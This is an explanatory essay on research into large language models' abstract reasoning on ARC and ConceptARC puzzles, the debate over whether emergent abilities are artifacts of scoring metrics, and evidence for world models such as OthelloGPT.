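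These results are now dated. GPT-3 and GPT-4 predate reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering, and Stevenson and colleagues first released their study in 2024. People still did better in a more recent comparison, *A2RBench* (2026). Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 39.8 percent of 108 abstract-rule problems, some with their symbols replaced, while 15 human participants averaged 68.5 percent. Google has since released a successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

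### The ARC puzzles and o3

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of colored-grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some transformation. The solver infers the rule and applies it to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right. In one puzzle, the rule is to cut out whatever is inside the largest rectangle. Chollet wanted the puzzles to depend only on basic knowledge that people share, such as what an object is, how to count small numbers and when one thing is inside another.

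In 2024 a contest offered $600,000 for a program that scored above 85 percent on a hidden set of puzzles. The best entry reached about 54 percent. That December, a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5 percent on a separate set, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle. People average 64 percent on a somewhat easier public set. On December 23, Mitchell published a post titled "Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?" In the subtitle, she granted that o3 "aces" the test and asked what that means.

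Her group published its answer the following October in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). The study used a simpler set of puzzles that Mitchell and two colleagues had introduced in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). The set has 480 test grids, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". The group compared o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with people recruited online for the 2023 study. As in the contest, the models received each grid as rows of digits, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each color. At medium reasoning effort and without tools, o3 solved 77.1 percent, Gemini 66.0 and Claude 60.2, while people solved 73 percent.

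### Right grids and unintended rules

Each model also had to write down the rule it had found. The researchers sorted these rules by hand according to whether they matched the puzzle designer's idea, fit the examples in an unintended way, or did not fit them. In one puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to list the least frequent values in ascending order and return the second smallest. This rule fit the examples and gave the right answer only because of the digits that happened to stand for the colors.

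The models gave the intended rule for 72.7 percent of correct answers from o3, 72.4 percent from Gemini and 80.3 percent from Claude (here with access to Python). Mitchell's keynote post rounds these to about 70 percent and gives about 90 percent for people. The researchers reached 91 percent for people by leaving out the 19 percent of correct answers whose rules were missing or too unclear to classify. With those included, the true share could be anywhere from 74 to 93 percent, and the low end is about level with o3 and Gemini and below Claude. Still, clearly unintended or wrong rules accompanied only 7 percent of people's correct answers, compared with 27 percent of o3's.

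People also saw colored pictures, whereas the models saw digits. People given only the digits might find numerical patterns too, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test this. They reply that earlier claims of humanlike reasoning on ARC were based on tests using the same digit format. This is a good reply to those claims, but it does not show how much of the difference between people and models comes from the format.

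When the models received pictures instead, their accuracy fell sharply. The figures below are percentages of all 480 grids, from tests in which the models could use Python. The figures for intended rules on digits combine the study's separate figures for right and wrong answers.

| Model | Digits: correct grid | Digits: intended rule | Pictures: correct grid | Pictures: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
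| o3 | 75.6 | 57.3 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46.0 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

With pictures, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the size of a grid or the position of an object, so accuracy understated their grasp of the rules. With digits, accuracy overstated that grasp for o3 and Gemini. Claude, an exception the paper's summary omits, found the intended rule slightly more often than it gave a correct answer, partly because some of its correct grids were in the wrong format and were counted as errors.

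In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) had already found that the version of GPT-4 that accepts images did substantially worse on these puzzles than the text version.

### Does a stated rule explain the answer?

All of this assumes that the rule a model writes is the one it used. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule matched the grid that came with it, and it did in more than 90 percent of cases, even when the grid was wrong. This rules out explanations that have nothing to do with the answer, but it doesn't show that the rule produced the grid. A model, like a person, could find an answer in some other way and then write a rule that fits it.

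Research on the intermediate steps that reasoning models write gives reasons for caution. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 experiment by Kambhampati's lab, in which replacing correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones did not reduce a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. Another study found that 30 to 60 percent of the steps written by open models had minimal effect on their answers to math questions. Mitchell told the magazine that the text "isn't necessarily faithful" to what happens inside the model. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, by contrast, holds that the company's model reasons as a human would. These findings apply only indirectly to the rules in the ConceptARC study, because those rules were part of the final answer, not intermediate steps.

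A better test is to change the feature that a suspicious rule depends on. The revised ConceptARC study, accepted for NeurIPS 2026, includes a small trial of this with GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model. The researchers replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and &, which should make no difference to someone who sees the digits as arbitrary labels for colors. In two runs on the original ARC puzzles, accuracy fell from 77 and 81 percent to 63 and 67 percent. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, it fell from about 23 percent to 17 and 13 percent.

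This supports the suspicion about numerical shortcuts without relying on what the model wrote about itself. It also limits that suspicion, because GPT-5.2 kept about four-fifths of the accuracy it had on the original puzzles. Some of the loss may have come from the unfamiliar symbols rather than from missing shortcuts.

### Five uses of one rule

By 2026 the best models had come close to the top of the original ARC, and its makers had released two successors, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Mitchell's other NeurIPS 2026 paper goes back to the original puzzles. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, reason that somebody who has really learned a rule can do more with it than fill in one grid. For each of 400 puzzles, they asked a model to:

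- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge whether new pairs of grids follow it;
- invent a new example;
- repair a faulty one;
- work backward from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

They tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. The models solved between 63 and 89 percent of the puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five tests on only 21 to 58 percent. The ranking also changed. Kimi had the lowest ordinary score but passed all five tests nearly twice as often as MiniMax. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five tests more than 8 percent of the time.

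Anyone would do worse if they had to pass five tests instead of one, and the paper has no human scores for comparison. Most people could not write the program. The researchers also ran most of the models at low reasoning effort. The results therefore show that an ordinary ARC score leaves out a good deal, but they don't show that people would maintain their scores where the models' scores fell.

The paper's most striking claim is that models often contradict a rule they have written correctly. When a model's program was right but its answer on another test was wrong, the program and the answer agreed only 21 percent of the time. But a low figure is almost guaranteed, because an answer that breaks the true rule will also conflict with a correct program for that rule. The model also took each test in a new conversation, where it could not see its earlier program. The figure does show that most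 of these errors did not come from applying a mistaken rule consistently.

Much of the problem may be that GPT-5.4 is unreliable. The researchers retested it on 20 puzzles for which it had passed all five tests. It failed at least once in 25.5 percent of trials when it took each of the five tests once, and in 20.2 percent when it took a single test five times. Varying the test therefore exposed only a few more failures than repeating it. An unreliable grasp of a rule is still a serious limitation for a user, and a single accuracy score would not show it.

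*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) looks inside the models instead of asking them for rules. The team, which includes two of Mitchell's coauthors but not Mitchell, generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. They tested only models whose internal workings are open to researchers, which are not the strongest available. The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of the test grids right. Each puzzle had ten test grids, and every model solved all ten on fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles. A solver with an independent 63 percent chance on each grid would get all ten right only about 1 percent of the time, so the models seem to have mastered some rules and not others.

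Mondorf and colleagues then compared the models' internal representations of different puzzles. Puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recoloring, removing or moving objects, clustered together even when their rules and scenes were quite different. Puzzles about the same concept, such as "inside and outside", clustered much less. This is evidence that the models form abstractions that carry over between puzzles, though not mainly the ones the benchmark's designers intended. It fits the earlier finding about unintended rules, and it does not depend on the models' own explanations. To find out whether a model uses these groupings to solve a puzzle, researchers would have to alter them and see whether its answers change.

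## Whether sudden "emergent" abilities come from the choice of metric

The experiments with altered alphabets and grids tested what particular models can do, while claims about emergence concern how abilities change as models get larger. If an ability can appear without warning, tests on a small model will not show what a larger one can do, including anything dangerous. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether abilities really appear this way or only seem to because of how they are scored.

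### Three-digit addition

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. As developers increase size, training data and computing power together, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that particular skills may not improve so smoothly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the version with 13 billion and 80 percent for the one with 175 billion. The paper compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than as a seasonal average.

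In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Performance stays near chance up to some model size, then rises well above it. They collected dozens of examples, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training task was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had suggested.

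### How steady progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Their argument starts from the scaling law. For a single token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, so p rises smoothly toward 1 as the loss falls smoothly.

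Now suppose that an answer is L tokens long and that the researcher uses exact match, which gives credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. A researcher who instead counts the wrong tokens will find L(1 − p) of them on average. For an answer of ten tokens, the two metrics give very different pictures of the same models:

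| Probability that a token is right | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the five errors but adds only 11 points to the exact-match score, while going from 0.90 to 0.99 removes less than one error and adds 55. A small test exaggerates the effect. The weakest model in the table gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it would most likely score zero on a test of 100 problems and seem to lack the ability completely.

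The same reasoning applies to the addition example. If the sums have four digits and the model gets each digit right independently, the three scores correspond to a per-digit accuracy of at most 32 percent, then 53 and 95 percent. Accuracy improves a lot, but fairly steadily for a thirtyfold or greater increase in size. The calculation is rough, because one token can hold several digits and errors are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge.

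### Tests of the metric explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four GPT models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. As model size increased, exact-match scores jumped for the longer answers, but performance improved smoothly when they counted the edits needed to correct the same answers. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

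Next they looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence, and exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for over 92 percent of the cases that Wei had identified by hand. That percentage is less remarkable if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics anyway. In a more direct test, they took multiple-choice tasks on which Google's LaMDA models' scores had jumped and found that the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

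Finally, they created jumps on purpose in networks that process images, where nobody had reported emergence. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers instead counted the reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff, an ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified several in a row correctly.

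The image experiments show that a metric can create a jump, and the arithmetic experiments make it likely that this happened with GPT-3. Schaeffer and colleagues do not rule out emergent abilities in language models. They add that BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family that some apparent jumps may be due to chance.

### Jumps that remain

Wei and colleagues had considered the metric explanation in their original paper. They measured loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose accuracy was still near chance. They thought the metric explanation was incomplete, partly because it did not predict the model size at which accuracy would start to rise.

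In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied to Schaeffer's paper that people often need an exactly correct answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is not useful to them. He also gave examples of emergence that remain when the metric changes. On a task that requires converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss curve itself bends sharply, and on some BIG-Bench tasks even metrics that give partial credit rise at the same model size as accuracy does.

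Wei's point about usefulness is consistent with the mathematics, because a jump in the exact-match score that results from p^L can still matter to a user. It is less clear whether anyone can forecast the jump. In principle, a developer could measure p, the per-token accuracy, in small models, extend the curve and calculate a larger model's exact-match score. But small errors in p produce large errors in the score. For a ten-token answer, a forecast of 0.90 gives a score of 35 percent, while 0.95 gives 60 percent. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that such forecasts worked. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar objection in Quanta Magazine in 2024, saying that the abilities were "still unpredictable" because Schaeffer's paper did not explain which metrics would show an abrupt improvement, or when.

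*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence against a purely metric-based explanation. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same text and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. Scores on eight datasets improved from the start of training, but scores on the other four, made up of exam questions and math word problems, stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and only then began to rise.

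Du and colleagues checked two of the four, the exam benchmarks MMLU and C-Eval, with continuous metrics. The average probability the models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but only up to the value a model gets by giving all four options equal probability. The models presumably learned to spread their guesses evenly before they learned which option was right. This weakens Schaeffer's test on LaMDA, because a smooth improvement in the Brier score can include a stage in which the model is still guessing.

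These results also change what it means for an ability to depend on size. With a fixed amount of training data, a model with N parameters has a loss of

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove and N₀ and α are constants. A loss threshold therefore corresponds to a particular size, and above it the ability seems to come from size. But a small model can also reach the threshold by training on more text. Du and colleagues cite LLaMA-13B, which beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU. They propose calling an ability emergent if it is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. What they found is a bend in the curve followed by gradual improvement, which is less dramatic than the sudden arrival that "emergence" suggests. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to their training text and tokens.

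In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues offered a different explanation based on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Many of the tests that Wei and colleagues collected supplied such examples, so a larger model might do better because it uses them better, not because it has acquired a separate ability for each task. Later training to follow instructions could have a similar effect. If this is right, dozens of emergent abilities reduce largely to one. That would make the list less mysterious, although learning a new task from a few examples is itself a fairly general ability.

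Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the dispute. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes even in very small models. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also found sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations. Many of these transitions occurred while a single model was training, so they are only indirect evidence for emergence as Wei defines it, which compares models of different sizes. The review leaves open which changes in behavior reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

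*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists checks for anyone who claims to have found an emergent ability. Researchers should use a continuous score where possible, separate easy items from hard ones, vary the prompts and remove the worked examples. They should also look for internal changes that come before the visible jump. Few of the cases in the list Wei and colleagues published in 2022 had been through all these checks at the time.

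### Mitchell's definition of emergence

Mitchell has written little about this dispute in her newsletter. In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, from September 2023, she used the word "emergent" only in passing, for behavior that sometimes looks like reasoning. She used "mirage" in that post for the models' reasoning skill, not for sudden jumps in scores. Two posts from February 2025 are about emergent world models. In a September 2025 post, she objected to claims by the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, including that AI had taught itself new languages. According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, she said that training data could explain such examples. None of the titles of her posts from August 2024 to October 2025 refers to the dispute over metrics.

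Mitchell's fullest treatment of emergence is *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), a paper with her Santa Fe colleague David Krakauer and the neuroscientist John Krakauer. They mention Schaeffer's result and the doubts about how general it is, but do not take a side. They argue that an ability is not emergent just because it improves suddenly or surprises observers. The system must have developed, suddenly or gradually, a new internal organization that permits coarse-graining, a description in terms of a few high-level variables that still predicts its behavior. For example, an engineer can use water's mass and pressure to predict its flow without tracking every molecule.

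They list five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- scaling, where adding more of the same components produces a new organization that has a simpler description;
- criticality, where a rapid change, such as a phase transition, does so;
- compression, where the system uses compressed internal representations to work more accurately or efficiently;
- novel bases, where it discovers an internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities;
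- generalization, where what it has learned on one task helps it with different ones.

A jump in accuracy satisfies the second condition only if a new organization comes with it. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a computer program that does not work until the programmer adds the last control loop. Its performance then improves suddenly, but nobody would call the improvement emergent.

They also distinguish two sources of complex behavior. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple parts following simple rules produce something complex, as when oxygen and silicon atoms form a quartz crystal with electrical properties that the separate atoms lack. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system such as a brain, an economy or an LLM takes in structure from a complex environment as it learns or evolves. An LLM may have absorbed an ability more or less directly from its training text, so its behavior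 alone cannot show that it has formed a new internal organization.

This is a reasonable demand for evidence, but training does not rule emergence out. Krakauer and colleagues accept flocking birds as a case of knowledge-in emergence, though evolution shaped the rules that each bird follows. They also call one neural network result an emergent capability. In work by Guth and Ménard, a change in how a network encoded its task coincided with a peak in its loss and came with better performance. This was a convolutional network, a type used mainly for images, not an LLM.

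### OthelloGPT

The best-known test of whether a language-type model forms such internal structure uses Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's pieces on an eight-by-eight board. Mitchell discusses the test in her February 2025 posts. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, she describes a world model as a compressed internal model that captures causes and can be used to make predictions. Such models range from a simple map to a simulator that can be used to work out what would happen if something changed. She knew of little evidence that LLMs have anything like a detailed simulator.

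*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes OthelloGPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on 20 million sequences of legal Othello moves. The network received only tokens such as E3 and D3, with no information about a board or rules, and learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. To test whether it also tracked the board, the researchers trained probes, separate programs that predict the contents of each square from the network's internal activity.

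Simple linear probes did badly. More powerful ones were about 98 percent accurate, but Mitchell was not impressed, because a powerful probe might compute the board from a record of the moves. She changed her mind after Neel Nanda and colleagues labeled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". With these labels, linear probes were 99.5 percent accurate. Nanda and colleagues also altered the activity that encoded the board, and the network's predicted moves changed to match. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed.

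In 2024 a group of students studied how OthelloGPT computes the board. They found many narrow rules, such as one that updates three squares if the last move was A4 and the two squares next to it are occupied. Some rules contradicted each other, but together they nearly always gave the right board. The students called this a "bag of heuristics". Mitchell suspects that such a collection would not work on a ten-by-ten board, for example, and concludes that there is still no strong evidence for abstract world models in LLMs. She thinks people probably use both heuristics and abstract models, but that limited memory and energy force them to form more general models.

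In her earlier post, Mitchell writes that Nanda and colleagues showed that the network used its encoding of the board to choose legal moves. But in the paper, she and the Krakauers write that there was "only weak evidence" of this, without explaining why. The experiment as she describes it in the post supports her earlier judgment, since changing the encoding changed the moves consistently. The paper's other objection is more convincing. If the encoding depends on a large collection of local rules, it may not be compressed enough to meet their definition.

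### Refutation or redefinition

Krakauer and colleagues define "emergence" differently from Wei, so their argument does not refute the observation that some scores rise abruptly with model size. Wei's definition depends on how performance changes between models, regardless of what happens inside them. Under Mitchell's definition, an ability that improves gradually could be emergent, and one that appears suddenly might not be. Schaeffer and colleagues challenge Wei more directly, because they accept his definition and dispute the evidence.

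The new definition does count against a conclusion that people may draw from the old one, that a large model has reorganized itself in some way. Wei and colleagues compared emergent abilities to phase transitions and took their general idea of emergence from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Both suggest such a reorganization, but a graph of accuracy cannot establish it. Not all scientists outside AI object to this use of the term, however. *Emergence* (2025), a survey that ranges from physics to sociology, credits Wei's paper with making the comparison to phase transitions "concrete and rigorous". Krakauer and colleagues themselves say that no single definition of emergence is generally accepted.

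For someone worried about what the next model will be able to do, predicting its abilities matters more than defining emergence. A dangerous ability would be just as dangerous if it came from a bag of heuristics. Mitchell's approach could still help if changes inside a model turn out to precede changes in its behavior, because researchers could then watch for those internal changes.

### Capability and intelligence

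Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator is very capable at arithmetic, but it cannot adapt its methods to a new kind of problem. They reserve "intelligence" for solving a broad range of problems quickly and with little effort, using a few compact ideas that can be modified and reused. Their example is the inverse square law, which physicists have applied by analogy to gravity, electrostatics and sound. They call this doing "more with less" and say that LLMs, with their enormous numbers of parameters and high energy use, have at best shown emergent capability.

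By this standard, a machine could solve more problems than any person and still not count as intelligent if it used brute force. People who care mainly about what a machine can do have little reason to adopt a definition that includes economy. But an economical system, with a few general ideas, should cope better with unfamiliar problems than one with millions of special rules, and researchers can test that without agreeing on a definition of intelligence.

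Krakauer and colleagues also point to learning from instruction. Monkeys and people can both learn two sets of associations between symbols by trial and error, and their brains come to represent the sets in a similar way. A person can reach the same result within minutes of hearing an explanation. Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody has yet demonstrated this kind of change in an LLM. LLMs do respond to explanations. When told that a version of Python counts from one, GPT-4 mostly picked the right items from lists. To test whether an explanation also reorganizes a model's internal representations, researchers could probe them before and after the model reads it.
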